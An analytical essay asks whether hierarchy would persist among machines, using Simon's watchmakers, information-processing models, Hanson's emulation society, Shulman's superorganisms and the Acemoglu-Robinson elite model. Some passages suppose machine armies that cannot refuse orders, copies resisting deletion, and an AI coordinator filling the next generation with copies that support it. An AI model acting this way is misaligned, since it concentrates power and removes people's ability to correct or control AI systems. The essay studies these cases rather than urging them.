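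The army's official purpose of deterring neighbours stays the same by stipulation. But armies also provide jobs and training, and their soldiers sometimes limit what a government can do by refusing to fire on a crowd. A machine army could deter neighbours just as well without doing any of this. Former soldiers would be safer but would lose their pay. Whoever controlled the software would gain a great deal, because a ruler would no longer need thousands of people to go along with an order. This is another case of drift, because the regulations stay the same while their effect on the balance between rulers and citizens changes.

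The two cases suggest that a new kind of holder is neither necessary nor sufficient for an institution to change. Rome's institutions changed while men of the same class held the offices. If machines replaced land registry clerks whose work required almost no judgement, the clerks would lose their jobs, but the registry might otherwise stay the same. An army is more likely to change because it depends so much on its members' willingness to obey.

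### Whether machines could have the same institution

Someone might object that the machine army is not an army. Hodgson cites the philosopher John Searle, who argued that people's beliefs about an institution are part of what makes it exist. A banknote, for example, is money only because people take it to be money. Two lines of museum robots that advance and retreat to illustrate a battle follow rules and have a commander of sorts, but nobody would call them an army. On this view, machines that followed military regulations without understanding duty, authority or an enemy would only reproduce the outward behaviour of an institution.

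One reply is to define the institution by its function. A clock is a device that keeps and shows the time, whether it has a spring or a quartz crystal. Likewise, an army is an organisation that uses or threatens coordinated force under command. The museum robots don't meet this definition because they would keep performing their display during a real invasion. The machine army meets it if it detects attacks, carries out orders and adjusts when the enemy does.

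Participants' understanding may also matter less than the objection assumes. Hodgson quotes Max Weber's remark that people follow some rules without formulating them in thought, and he notes that few of us could fully state the grammar of our own language. But not every regularity is a rule. The economist Friedrich Hayek came close to defining rules that broadly, and Hodgson replies that such a definition would include the beating of the heart.

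Hodgson's own criteria fall between these positions. A rule must be socially transmitted, carry some sense of what one ought to do, and be possible to state, so that members can identify a breach. Observers could check most of this in machines by seeing whether they notice breaches, correct or penalise one another, and teach the rule to newcomers. To tell custom from instinct, Hodgson suggests looking for very different rules in similar environments. If two fleets of identical machines settled on different systems of rank, their ranks would look like customs. Observers would find it harder to tell whether a machine has a sense of "ought" or only a disposition to act as if it did. But Hodgson grants that we can observe even human institutions only through behaviour.

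The objection still has some force. Mahoney and Thelen stress that no rule can cover every situation and that rules work only against a background of shared assumptions. When those assumptions shift, the institution can change in practice while its formal rules stay the same. Suppose regulations require an army to spare enemies who surrender. Human soldiers would recognise many forms of surrender, but machines might recognise only the gestures on a list. The two armies would behave identically until someone surrendered in a way that wasn't on the list. A functional test would eventually find the difference, but perhaps only after people had died.

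Some institutions matter in large part because of how their participants understand them. Machines that exchanged rings and filed joint tax returns, for example, would not obviously be married. Hierarchy and war also depend on shared understanding, but much of their importance comes from their effects on those involved, so defining them by function leaves out less.

### What a claim of persistence must specify

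A functional definition can also be too loose. If hierarchy is whatever coordinates large numbers of agents, then a market among equals is a hierarchy, and again no evidence could disprove the claim that hierarchy persists. Acemoglu and Robinson write that a useful framework must specify which aspects of institutions can change and which tend to persist. Someone making a forecast about machines would therefore have to name the feature, the population and the period in advance, state which of the five answers must stay "no", and describe an outcome that would prove the forecast wrong.

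The claim that "hierarchy will persist among machines" cannot be proved wrong, since its defenders could always point to some program with more say than another. A better forecast is that, ten years after machines take over every post in a defence ministry, most large operations will still depend on orders that subordinates cannot refuse without penalty. This forecast is about rules and enforcement, so it could hold even if the holders, the purpose and the winners changed. It would fail if units planned most operations by negotiation and could withdraw freely.

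It also matters whether a feature has lasted or has disappeared and come back. If machines inherited a ministry's ranks and kept them, perhaps that was only because nobody had bothered to redesign the ministry. If they abolished the ranks and similar ones reappeared within a few years, that would be much better evidence that something about large organisations produces hierarchy whoever belongs to them. If a forecast counts both outcomes as "persistence", it could come true and we still wouldn't know which explanation was right.

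## Kinds of hierarchy, and which of them machines would need

The word "hierarchy" covers at least five arrangements, which can have different causes. If ranks reappeared in a ministry that had abolished them, the explanation would depend on which of these arrangements had returned.

| Sense | Definition |
|---|---|
| Nested structure | A system consists of parts that themselves consist of parts |
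| Command hierarchy | Some positions give orders that others must follow |
| Dominance | An individual gets its way by force or threat |
| Prestige | Others defer willingly to someone they admire or want to learn from |
| Stratification | Groups differ lastingly in wealth, standing or rights |

A society can have any of these without some of the others. Some foraging peoples live in families grouped into camps, with no chief who can give orders. Pilots must normally obey an air traffic controller's instructions about when to land, although they may earn more than the controller, who has no say in their careers. A hen that drives another away from food has dominance but gives no orders. The members of a chess club may all defer to its best player, who cannot make them do anything. A rich family and a poor one can live in the same valley for generations without either commanding the other.

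Nesting and command are especially easy to confuse. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the organisation theorist Herbert Simon uses "hierarchy" for any system that divides into subsystems, which divide in turn down to some lowest level. He includes systems with no subordination, and calls a chain of bosses a "formal hierarchy". By his definition, a book is a hierarchy of chapters, sections and paragraphs, and a diamond is a very flat hierarchy. His arguments that hierarchy is common therefore don't show that chains of command are common.

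Command is also separate from pay. Simon argued that chief executives earn more in larger firms because those firms have more ranks. But as Capital as Power's *A Second Look at Hierarchy* (2021) points out, this explanation works only if pay rises with rank, which the pyramid alone doesn't guarantee. If each rank earns 50% more than the one below, the chief executive earns about 3.4 times as much as the lowest-ranked worker in a firm with four ranks, and about 5.1 times as much in a firm with five. A machine organisation could set the increase at zero, so that every rank earned the same, without changing the chain of command.

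### The two watchmakers

Simon's best-known argument for nesting is a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. If he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

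Suppose that each time a watchmaker adds a part, the chance of an interruption is *p* = 0.01. Tempus finishes a watch he has started with probability (1 − *p*)^1000, or about 44 times in a million. Hora finishes a unit with probability (1 − *p*)^10, or about nine times in ten, but he has to complete 111 units per watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself). Simon estimates that Tempus loses about 100 parts' worth of work per interruption and Hora about five. From these figures, he concludes that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

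That is somewhat too high, because each unit Hora completes takes him ten parts' worth of work, not five. The expected number of additions needed to get through *n* parts without an interruption is ((1 − *p*)^−*n* − 1)/*p*. This gives about 2.3 million additions for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, a ratio of nearly 2,000. The correction hardly affects Simon's argument that complex systems arise far more quickly if there are stable intermediate forms, and he warned against taking his estimate seriously when applied to biology. He argues that nested systems are common in nature because they are the complex forms that have had time to evolve. He also suggests, as a "fancy" for historians to judge, that the argument applies to empires. Alexander built his from large political units that already existed, and after his death it broke up into some of the same units.

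Machines could also escape the watchmaker's problem by saving unfinished work to a file. If Tempus could save his watch after adding each part, he would need only about 1,010 additions, fewer than Hora needs. A saved file is a stable intermediate form, but it need not consist of separate units. The parable therefore gives a society of software less reason to use nested units than it gives a watchmaker.

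### Rooms, walls and departments

Simon's other argument, which does not depend on interruptions, uses an imagined building whose outer walls let no heat through. Fairly good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, the temperature varies between cubicles. After a few hours, the cubicles in each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ greatly. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

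Let *r*ᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of difference in temperature. If we put these rates in a table, with the cubicles listed room by room, the large values form square blocks along the diagonal, and the values outside them are zero or small. Simon calls such a system "nearly decomposable". Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and is affected by them only in aggregate in the long run. So once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough.

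People in a firm also deal mostly with colleagues in their own department. If machines ran a country, the group that controlled its ports would not need to follow each decision of the group that ran its hospitals. It might need to know only how much electricity the hospitals would use. This arrangement limits how much each agent has to know and how far a local mistake can spread, which helps even software that never loses its work.

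But real systems also have links that cut across their departments. Simon himself mentions consumer spending, which affects almost every industry at once. Paul Cilliers, who wrote the introduction to a reprint of Simon's *The architecture of complexity*, agrees that hierarchy is essential to complex systems but thinks Simon was a little optimistic in hoping that cross-cutting links matter less. Their effects are nonlinear and therefore hard to predict. Machine societies could have an unusually strong link of this kind. If copies of one program ran both the ports and the hospitals, a single flaw could make both fail on the same day, even if the two groups of copies never communicated.

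### What the number of links shows

People often argue that hierarchy is unavoidable because large numbers of agents have to coordinate. Linking each of 1,000 agents directly to every other takes 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 links. A tree, which has exactly one path between any two agents, takes only 999. If each agent directs ten others, a tree holds 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 agents within three steps of the top. If every agent in the fully linked group sent a report to every other, each would have to read 999 reports, whereas in the tree each reads at most ten from below.

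Hora's watch also adds up to 1,111, with 1,000 parts and 111 units. It has the same shape, but no part is in charge. A diagram of links doesn't show whether the agents at the top give orders, collect reports or only pass messages on.

A group can also save links without putting anyone at the top. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has links to ten others chosen at random. That takes 5,000 links, about five times as many as a tree but only 1% of the number in a fully linked group, and a message can usually get from any agent to any other in four or five steps. Such a network can lose a few links and still hold together, whereas a tree splits in two if it loses any link. The arithmetic is a good argument for nesting or some other way of coordinating with few links, but it is no reason to give the agents at the top more wealth, more rights or permanent positions.

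### Hierarchies that process information

Economists have asked what managers add to a firm if nobody is lazy or dishonest. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993), Roy Radner models managers as information processors with limited capacity. He measures a firm's efficiency by how many processors it uses and how long it takes to act on new information.

*The Hierarchical Organization of Management in the Firm* (Cukrowski 1995) explains how the model works. Suppose a firm must add up 1,024 sales figures before it can decide how much to produce, and each processor can add one figure a minute. A single processor needs 1,024 minutes. If 32 processors take 32 figures each, they have their subtotals after 32 minutes and need five more to combine them in pairs, for a total of 37 minutes. In general, *P* processors need *N*/*P* + log₂*P* minutes to add *N* figures, assuming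 that *P* is a power of two, the figures divide evenly and messages take no time. With 512 processors the job takes 11 minutes, so adding 480 processors to the first 32 saves only 26 minutes.

The processor that ends up with the grand total is at the top of this structure, but it gives no orders. It added raw figures at the start, like all the others, and a different processor could take its place. Oddly, in the efficient arrangement each manager has one direct subordinate at every level below. Radner noted that AT&T called this "skip-level reporting", but that it didn't seem to be widespread. Cukrowski quotes him as writing in 1992 that research had not yet explained business hierarchies on economic grounds alone, and that the explanation might often be more sociological and psychological. If so, machines might need such hierarchies less than firms do.

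Cukrowski disagrees with Radner about the economics of dividing work among several processors. He shows that it is worthwhile only if there are decreasing returns to scale in processing information, meaning that an office with twice the staff and equipment takes longer to handle twice the data. The workload must also be large enough to justify the extra step of combining results. Without decreasing returns, a firm should put all its resources into one processor. Whether machines need this kind of hierarchy therefore depends partly on engineering. If engineers could make a single processor as fast as they liked by adding hardware, it could do everything. But a single device's speed is limited, so machines would probably have to divide large tasks.

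*Hierarchies and information-processing organizations* analyses organisations that divide a task among as few agents as possible and then use as few connections between them as possible. For many problems, the most efficient design is not a hierarchy. When each subordinate has only one superior, some of the members' capacity often goes unused.

Another explanation, from Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (2000), is that hierarchy is a natural arrangement when it is hard to find out who can solve a given problem. Production workers learn to solve the common or easy problems and pass the rest to specialists. If a repair service has twenty workers, and each meets nine routine problems and one difficult one a day, training all of them to solve the difficult ones would be wasteful if one expert could handle all twenty.

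This reason would be weaker among machines, because developers can train one system and copy what it has learned to all the others. But a large model that can solve the hard problems may still be much more expensive to run than a small one, so it could make sense for small models to handle routine cases and refer the rest to the large one.

The expert in such a system need not be anyone's boss. *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2005) shows that a model of the same division of labour fits both firms and consulting or referral markets, where workers could buy help from the expert. In the model, organisation reduces wage inequality among workers but increases income inequality among the most skilled. The second effect could disappear among machines if anyone could copy the best expert, because competition between the copies would push the price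 of its advice down to roughly the cost of running it. If one owner controlled the copying, they could keep the price high, and the inequality would come from ownership rather than skill.

### Which causes of rank machines would have

Some causes of rank among people depend on having a human body and a human life. Strength and age affect who can threaten whom. Parents favour their own children and leave them land, titles and connections, which is one way stratification outlasts a lifetime. People also care about standing for its own sake, so they may resist a useful reform that would humiliate them. Designed machines might have no relatives, heirs or pride.

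Machines would have other sources of advantage, however. A program with more hardware can consider more options than its rivals in the same time. One that controls the electricity supply can bargain with those that need it. One that holds administrators' passwords can change other programs. The greatest advantage may be the power to decide which programs to copy, alter and delete. In human society, such powers are divided among parents, schools, employers and executioners.

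Unequal hardware doesn't by itself create classes. A data centre might give one program a thousand processors for an hour and then give them to another whose task had become more urgent. Classes would form if the same programs kept the advantage when the tasks changed, for example because fast programs earned more and used the money to rent the hardware that kept them fast. A rich human's estate is divided among heirs at death, but a program could keep accumulating wealth for as long as it ran.

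### Hanson's emulation society

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) gives the most detailed account of rank among copied human minds, or emulations. In it, all the copies of one human form a "clan". The most productive clans, each of which has a single name, such as "John", know one another well and discriminate against less common clans. Emulations trust their clans more than we trust our families, and clans act as units in finance, politics and wage negotiations.

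Hanson expects speeds to cluster at levels about eight times apart, which would make the castes based on speed fairly distinct. An emulation costs roughly in proportion to its speed. Managers run fast, which lets them supervise more people. A manager with ten subordinates and an eight-hour day has 48 minutes for each of them. If the manager runs eight times as fast as the subordinates, each gets 6.4 hours of the manager's attention in the same day.

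Strong central rulers are also easier to sustain. They run faster than their subjects and can put short-lived copies of themselves in positions that need trust. They can also reassure wary citizens with "safes", sealed spaces where copies of the ruler and a citizen discuss a secret and send out only a single yes or no.

In Hanson's world of emulations, individual wages are more equal than ours because nearly all of them are close to subsistence, but speeds and lifespans are much less equal, and so are cities, firms and families. Wages alone would therefore be a misleading measure of stratification, because a typical worker is much slower than the ruling class.

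Hanson says in Klein's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that most emulations would be "spurs", copies that end or retire after a few hours. He expects them to see this as forgetting part of a day rather than as death. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* objects that every spur would be a fully aware copy of a human mind with its own identity, so ending it could cause major conflict. But it concedes that spurs with only enough computing time for their tasks would have little opportunity to plan a revolt.

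If the reviewer is right, the people who decide when spurs end would hold power over unwilling subjects, and Hanson's society would contain much more dominance than he expects. Deleting spurs would involve hardly any dominance if Hanson is right. The organisation charts would be identical, so we couldn't tell which kind of hierarchy this was without knowing what spurs want.

### Groups that sacrifice their members

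In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour emulations who don't mind being deleted. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. They might do this because they regard another copy's survival as their own, or because they value the cause more than their lives. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third of the philosophers asked accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies.

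A person's productivity rises and falls during the day, partly because of fatigue, so a firm could save an emulation at its most productive moment. It could then start a fresh copy from that moment for each short task and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. A superorganism could also improve its members by trying different kinds of training on thousands of copies, keeping the best and deleting the rest. Because experience can change a copy's values, members could agree to be replaced before they drifted from the group's aims.

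As in Hanson's account, copying would push wages down to about subsistence. A group that was even modestly more productive could then outbid the others for hardware, and self-concerned emulations who lived on their wages could no longer afford to exist. A country might ban superorganisms, but with the economy doubling perhaps every few weeks, it could soon fall behind a country that allowed them. Shulman adds that superorganisms would have a military advantage, since one might accept the loss of 90% of its members in a war if it could quickly replace them. He allows that a singleton able to control these pressures could prevent this outcome.

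The argument requires that copying take few resources, that rival groups compete for the same hardware, and that copies reliably pass on the willingness to be deleted. Each condition is plausible, but all three must hold. Even then, competition selects for self-sacrifice rather than rank. The members of a superorganism could be completely equal and still treat outsiders as subjects. Shulman describes how copies from a single saved state could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, with perhaps one copy watching every other resident. He thinks a state staffed this way could enforce either a liberal constitution or permanent totalitarianism. But he also describes superorganisms that enforce treaties with inspection teams drawn from each side, which would let them cooperate without one commanding the other.

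### Do identical copies have a hierarchy?

Suppose that 1,111 copies of one program share a goal and follow one plan. One copy assigns work to ten others, which assign work to a hundred, which assign work to a thousand. This hierarchy is nested, but it seems to involve no dominance or prestige, because no copy threatens another and none has a reason to admire another for abilities they all have.

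It is less clear whether the copies have a chain of command. Swapping the copy at the top with one at the bottom before work starts would change nothing, so the individuals don't differ in rank, but their positions might. Soon after work begins, the copies will have seen different things. Suppose the top copy has ordered a convoy across a bridge, and a copy at the bridge finds a crack. If that copy must send the convoy across anyway or be replaced, the group has a command hierarchy, even though all its members began with the same mind and want the same thing. If it may hold the convoy until the others have heard about the crack, the order was only a default. If the copies cannot depart from the plan at all, the group is one large piece of equipment, like an army of machines that can't disobey.

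Whether copies become stratified depends on what happens to them when they finish their tasks. If every copy ends then, none is at a lasting disadvantage. But under Shulman's scheme, the group keeps a saved version and makes all its new members from that. Copies that believed they would live on in the saved version would not feel disadvantaged. Others might see the saved version as permanently privileged, because the copies made from it would have no descendants.

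### What carries over to designed AI

An obvious objection to Hanson and Shulman is that both begin with human minds. Hanson's emulations care about status because the people whose brains were scanned cared about it. He also assumes engineers can change them only slightly, so jobs have to suit minds much like ours. Shulman's superorganisms beat rivals who are afraid to die. Designed AI might neither care about status nor fear death.

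Developers could try to train a system to accept deletion instead of searching for the rare person willing to be deleted a hundred million times. Companies already start many copies of a language model from the same saved state and end them when their tasks are done. But if all designed systems accepted deletion, none would gain an advantage from it, and competition could not favour the trait. Shulman's argument would apply only if some systems resisted. The gain from avoiding fatigue might also be small, because software does not need sleep. Large-scale training experiments would still be useful, as would resetting copies to keep their aims from drifting.

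The parts of Hanson's account that depend on hardware carry over better to designed machines. Any software costs more to run faster, and a faster coordinator can deal with more subordinates whether or not anyone admires it. Designed machines therefore have some reason to give coordinating roles to fast systems, but no obvious reason to treat those systems as an upper class, unless they learned to do so from human writing. They might still keep track records, which would work something like prestige, since an agent that can't check every report needs to know whose reports have been accurate.

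Machines don't always need commands to settle conflicts. Two delivery robots that meet on a narrow bridge can follow a rule that the one going uphill has priority. Commands are most useful when no rule covers the case and there is too little time to reach agreement, for example if a fire blocks both ends of the bridge. Such an emergency is a reason to give one agent authority for the next few minutes, but that agent doesn't need to have authority in the next emergency, or any advantage once the fire is out.

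Control over copying is more likely to turn such temporary authority into lasting rank. A coordinator that could choose which programs to copy might fill the next generation with systems that supported it, even without any pride or love of power, because it judged that they would do the job best. Designers could guard against this by having separate bodies control copying and assign work, and by changing the members of both. If one group of copies kept both powers indefinitely, it would be a ruling class even if all programs had the same hardware and equal titles.

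## The argument that hierarchy survives every change of rulers

History gives people another reason to expect ranks among machines. People have overthrown kings, landlords and colonial governments many times, and they have usually ended up with somebody above them again. Anyone who infers from this that machines would have ranks too is relying on three premises:

1. Hierarchy has outlasted past upheavals.
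2. It did so because of causes that do not depend on who rules.
3. Those causes would operate among machines.

If all three premises are true and the causes are enough to produce hierarchy by themselves, hierarchy would continue in a machine-run civilization. If the causes also require human ambition, they could operate among machines without producing ranks. The premises also have to be about the same kind of hierarchy. For example, the fact that rich families stay rich is evidence about stratification but gives little reason to expect chains of command.

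### Michels and Pareto

The sociologist Robert Michels proposed an "iron law of oligarchy" in *Political Parties* (1911). He studied Europe's socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats, because they were committed to equality. If a few leaders ran even these parties, he reasoned, organisation itself had to be the cause.

In his account, a party with hundreds of thousands of members is too large to decide everything in meetings, so it delegates work to full-time officials. They become skilled at finance and negotiation, and they control the party's newspapers, funds and agenda. Most members stay away from meetings and are grateful that someone else does the work. The leaders, some of them former workers, would lose income and standing if they went back to the factory, so they come to treat keeping their posts as an aim in itself. A challenger can beat them only by building another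 organisation, where the same process repeats.

Michels's law has exceptions even among people. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Lipset, Trow and Coleman described an American printers' union in which two internal parties competed and members regularly voted leaders out. One reason they gave was that union officials lived much as printers did, so they had little to lose by leaving office. This case supports Michels's account of why leaders cling to their posts, but it also shows that oligarchy depends on conditions an organisation can change.

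Several of those conditions would be weaker among machines. Developers could copy an official's skills to every member, and a program would not necessarily find meetings dull or dread returning to its old job. But control of information would still matter. If every report in a machine organisation passed through one agent, that agent would decide what the others knew, whatever its motives.

In *The Mind and Society* (1916), the economist Vilfredo Pareto described a "circulation of elites" in which rulers change constantly but the division between rulers and ruled remains. The circulation is between two temperaments, which he called foxes and lions. Foxes rule by cunning and compromise, and lions by force and conviction. A governing elite tends to fill up with foxes, who are good at making deals but reluctant to fight. Capable lions then accumulate among the governed and eventually push the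 elite out. Once in power, the lions need clever administrators, so foxes begin to rise again.

Pareto's theory explains why elites are replaced better than it explains why there is a governing minority at all. He assumed that people differ greatly in ability and temperament, but a population of copies would have no such differences, at least at first. The theory is also hard to refute, because after any elite falls one can say that it contained too many foxes.

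Gaetano Mosca, an Italian contemporary, had a simpler explanation. A small group can organise, and each member of the majority then faces it alone. *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) quotes his claim that the minority "is organized for the very reason that it is a minority", and turns the idea into a model that predicts when a change of formal rules will make no difference.

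### How an elite can cancel out democracy

The model has a few landowners and a very large number of workers. Labour markets can be competitive, or landowners can use political power to push wages down to what workers could earn on their own, for example in small-scale farming. Each period has four steps:

1. Each landowner decides how much to spend on de facto power, such as lobbying, bribery or paramilitaries.
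2. Chance determines how well the citizens organise. In a democracy, they also have a fixed advantage from their formal power.
3. The stronger side chooses the labour rules for this period and the political regime for the next.
4. Landowners pay wages, and the next period begins.

Landowners invest in power because each can noticeably affect the result, while citizens don't because there are so many of them that no one person's contribution would matter.

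Let *M* be the number of landowners, *θ* what each one spends, *φ* the power that one unit of spending buys, and *η* the citizens' advantage in a democracy. The landowners' combined power is then *φMθ*. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the citizens' power, leaving out the democratic advantage, is no more than *x*, and let *f* be the corresponding density, which measures how quickly that probability rises. In nondemocracy (*N*) and democracy (*D*), the landowners win with probabilities

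*p*(*N*) = *F*(*φMθ*(*N*)) and *p*(*D*) = *F*(*φMθ*(*D*) − *η*).

A landowner spends until the last unit is worth exactly what it costs. If *S* is the value of victory to one landowner, this means that

*φf*(*φMθ*(*N*)) × *S* = 1 and *φf*(*φMθ*(*D*) − *η*) × *S* = 1.

*S* consists of the extra income from cheap labour this period, plus the discounted benefit of starting the next period without democracy. It is the same in both equations because victory brings the same things whichever regime the period began in. The two values of *f* must therefore be equal. Since *f* is falling at the equilibrium, the amounts in brackets must be equal too, which gives

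*θ*(*D*) = *θ*(*N*) + *η*/(*φM*), and so *p*(*D*) = *p*(*N*).

Each landowner spends more in a democracy, and the extra spending exactly cancels the citizens' advantage.

Suppose there are ten landowners, one unit of spending buys one unit of power, and democracy gives citizens an advantage of 20. In a nondemocracy, each landowner spends 5, giving them a combined power of 50, and they win 80% of the time. In a democracy, each spends 7, giving them a combined power of 70. Subtracting the citizens' advantage leaves 50, so the landowners still win 80% of the time.

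These amounts are an equilibrium if, for instance, cheap labour is worth 98.2 to each landowner per period. Avoiding democracy also saves each of them 2 in the next period, which is worth 1.8 now if they value next period's money at 90% of today's. Winning is therefore worth 100 to each landowner. If one more unit of power raises the chance of winning by one percentage point, it is worth 1, the same as it costs.

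Acemoglu and Robinson call this result "invariance" because the odds of winning stay the same. Workers in the example still win, and get competitive wages, in a fifth of all periods, but they would win just as often without democracy. Democracy's only economic effect is that landowners spend more on the struggle. Raising the citizens' advantage a little makes them worse off, because landowners then have more to fear from democracy and spend enough to win more often.

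### What breaks invariance

Exact invariance depends on special assumptions, including that each unit of spending buys the same amount of power and that democracy adds a fixed amount to the citizens' strength. Acemoglu and Robinson also work out what happens under other conditions.

| Changed condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Democracy makes bribery and violence less effective | *p*(*D*) < *p*(*N*), so workers do better in democracy |
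| Landowners who regain power cannot fully restore low wages at once | *p*(*D*) < *p*(*N*) |
| Ending democracy takes more power than controlling its labour rules | *p*(*D*) > *p*(*N*), so low wages are more common in democracy |
| The citizens' advantage is so large that one landowner's spending alone could not affect the result | Democracy can become permanent |

The strangest case is "captured democracy", in which democracy brings lower wages. Landowners in a democracy spend partly to control wages and partly for a chance to end democracy. Even when they fail to end it, the spending often gives them control over wages. In the model, citizens keep the democracy because they are assumed to value it for reasons other than pay. The result also depends on an assumption about probabilities, namely that *f* falls over its whole range.

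In every version of the model, the same landowners own the land before and after the regime changes. The model therefore shows how a hierarchy could survive a change in political rules, but it is not evidence that a hierarchy would survive new rulers. Acemoglu and Robinson expect an elite to make up for lost formal power only if reforms do not radically alter the political structure, the elite's membership or its sources of income. A machine takeover might alter all three.

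### Planters after slavery

The argument's main historical case is the American South. Before the Civil War, income per person there was about 70% of the national average. Slavery ended in 1865 and former slaves gained the vote, but the economy still depended on plantations and on poorly paid workers with little schooling. Income fell to about half the national average and stayed near that level until the 1940s.

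The planters had lost formal power but kept their land after President Andrew Johnson vetoed a plan to give freed people 40 acres each. In 1865 Alabama passed a vagrancy law and a law against "enticing" workers away from their employers. The Ku Klux Klan used terror to keep black workers on the plantations. After federal troops left in 1877, Southern states used poll taxes and literacy tests to stop black people, and many poor white people, from voting.

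Many of the same families stayed in the elite after the Civil War. In five Alabama counties that the historian Jonathan Wiener studied, 18 of the 25 largest landholders in 1870 came from families that had been in the planter elite in 1860. But the elite was not a closed group even before the war. Only 110 of its 236 members in 1850 were still in it ten years later. The planter class lasted even as many of its members dropped out of it, much as Pareto would have expected.

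The system broke down after the Second World War. Black Southerners left in large numbers, and by the end of the 1950s machines were picking half the cotton in the main cotton states. The civil rights movement, court rulings and federal laws then made it harder for planters to control politics. In the model's terms, planters gained less from cheap labour and got less power for the same spending on intimidation.

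The history fits the model well, but Acemoglu and Robinson present it as an illustration and say it is not a test. They chose cases in which an economic system had persisted, so we cannot infer from these cases how often reforms succeed. A great deal also changed under what they call persistence. Planters tried to bring back gang labour and failed, and they could no longer sell a worker's children. On the five questions about institutional change, the rules and the means of enforcement both changed, though most of the winners stayed the same.

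Liberia, another of their examples, comes closer to a real change of rulers. Freed slaves from the United States began to settle there in the 1820s. Their descendants, who were about 3–5% of the population by the 1960s, ruled the country through one party from 1877 to 1980 and treated it almost as a colony. The settlers had been at the bottom of one hierarchy, yet they built another. They may have been copying the society they had left, and machines that learn from human records might do the same.

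### The grandchildren of China's landlords

China's revolutions were a much harsher test of whether an elite could last. In *Persistence Despite Revolutions*, Alesina, Seror and colleagues (2020) studied how rich rural families fared after the Communist Revolution of the 1950s and the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76. The first took their land. The second closed secondary schools and universities for long periods, then kept the families' children out when they reopened.

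The researchers digitised county chronicles that recorded who owned land before and after the Communist Revolution. They also linked a large modern survey of Chinese households to the "class labels" that families received at the start of the revolution. They counted landlords and rich peasants, roughly the top tenth of the population, as the old elite. The study compared three generations: people who grew up before the revolutions, their children, who lived through them, and their grandchildren, who were born after about 1965 and grew up as schools reopened and private business returned.

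In the short run, the levelling worked. Elite households had owned six times as much land as others, and afterwards they owned no more than poor peasants. Within counties, the Gini coefficient for land, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything, fell from 0.5 to less than 0.1. The middle generation of elite families was no wealthier than its neighbours and, if anything, had less schooling.

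Yet by 2010 the grandchildren of the old elite earned 16% more a year than other people of their generation and had completed over 11% more years of schooling. The 16% comes from the study's March 2021 revision. The first version, *Persistence through Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020), put the difference at 17%.

Hidden wealth is unlikely to explain the grandchildren's advantage, since the state had collectivised the land and the old elite were more likely than others to go hungry in the famine of 1959–61. Alesina and colleagues found evidence for two other explanations. One is what parents pass on at home. The grandchildren did better on reading tests than other people with the same schooling. They also worked longer hours and were more likely to regard effort as important to success. These patterns were much stronger among those who lived with their parents, and absent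 among those whose parents had died early. The other explanation is kinship. The old elite tended to marry one another, and their grandchildren's advantage was larger in counties with strong clans.

The study is impressive evidence that a family's advantages can outlast the loss of its property, but weaker evidence that a hierarchy will persist. There is always a top tenth of earners, and the study mainly measures whose grandchildren are in it. The old elite's grandchildren had a 14.5% chance of being there, compared with 10% if grandparents made no difference, so most did not regain their families' place. The comparable figure for the United States is 14.1%, although the researchers extrapolated it from data on two generations.

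China's revolutions produced a new Communist elite that excluded most of the old one, but it too earned more than ordinary households. This is better evidence for the premise that hierarchy outlasts upheavals. Even while the Party was levelling land ownership, and differences in wealth almost disappeared from the villages for a time, the Party itself remained a chain of command.

### Which causes would operate among machines

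The two Chinese channels would do little for human families in an economy run by machines. Reading well and working long hours helped the landlords' grandchildren because employers and customers paid for the results. If machines did all the work, a family that had lost its property could not use skill and effort to regain its position.

Machines might have a form of inheritance too. Developers sometimes train new systems on the output of older ones, which can pass on habits as well as skills, and copies of one program might favour each other as members of Hanson's clans do. But this inheritance would be easier to interrupt than the Chinese one. The revolutionaries could close schools but not supervise every conversation at home, whereas whoever controlled the computers could retrain or delete every copy of a program. That power would itself be a serious source of hierarchy.

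The landowner model is more useful for a period when people still own the machines. Machines could lobby, watch opponents and guard property more cheaply than human employees, so each unit of an owner's spending would buy more power. In the basic model, this always raises the elite's chance of winning. Citizens might also become weaker once nobody needed their labour. But owners would gain nothing from holding down human wages if they no longer hired humans, just as mechanical pickers made cheap labour less important to the planters. They would probably fight over taxes and welfare payments instead, and a rich elite could still win most of these contests.

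The model would be much harder to apply if only machines were left, because it requires a small group that gains at the expense of a large one. Landowners in the model gain from repression because a free market would pay workers more than the workers could earn on their own. If copying had already pushed machines' wages down to the cost of running them, as Hanson and Shulman expect for emulations, repression could not lower wages any further. Rival programs might still fight over hardware or the right to make copies, but only if they had lasting interests of their own.

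Mosca's explanation is the weakest here, because it depends on the majority being unable to organise, and copies with the same aims might organise easily. Small groups would then lose their usual advantage, but this wouldn't guarantee equality. The copies might form a new hierarchy in which they, as the majority, ruled everyone else.

### Drives and positions

The theories above mostly explain hierarchy by the structure of groups, while psychological accounts put more weight on what individuals want. The psychologists Jim Sidanius and Felicia Pratto, for example, developed a questionnaire that measures how much a person wants some groups to rank above others. If such preferences are the main cause of hierarchy, machines without them might not form hierarchies.

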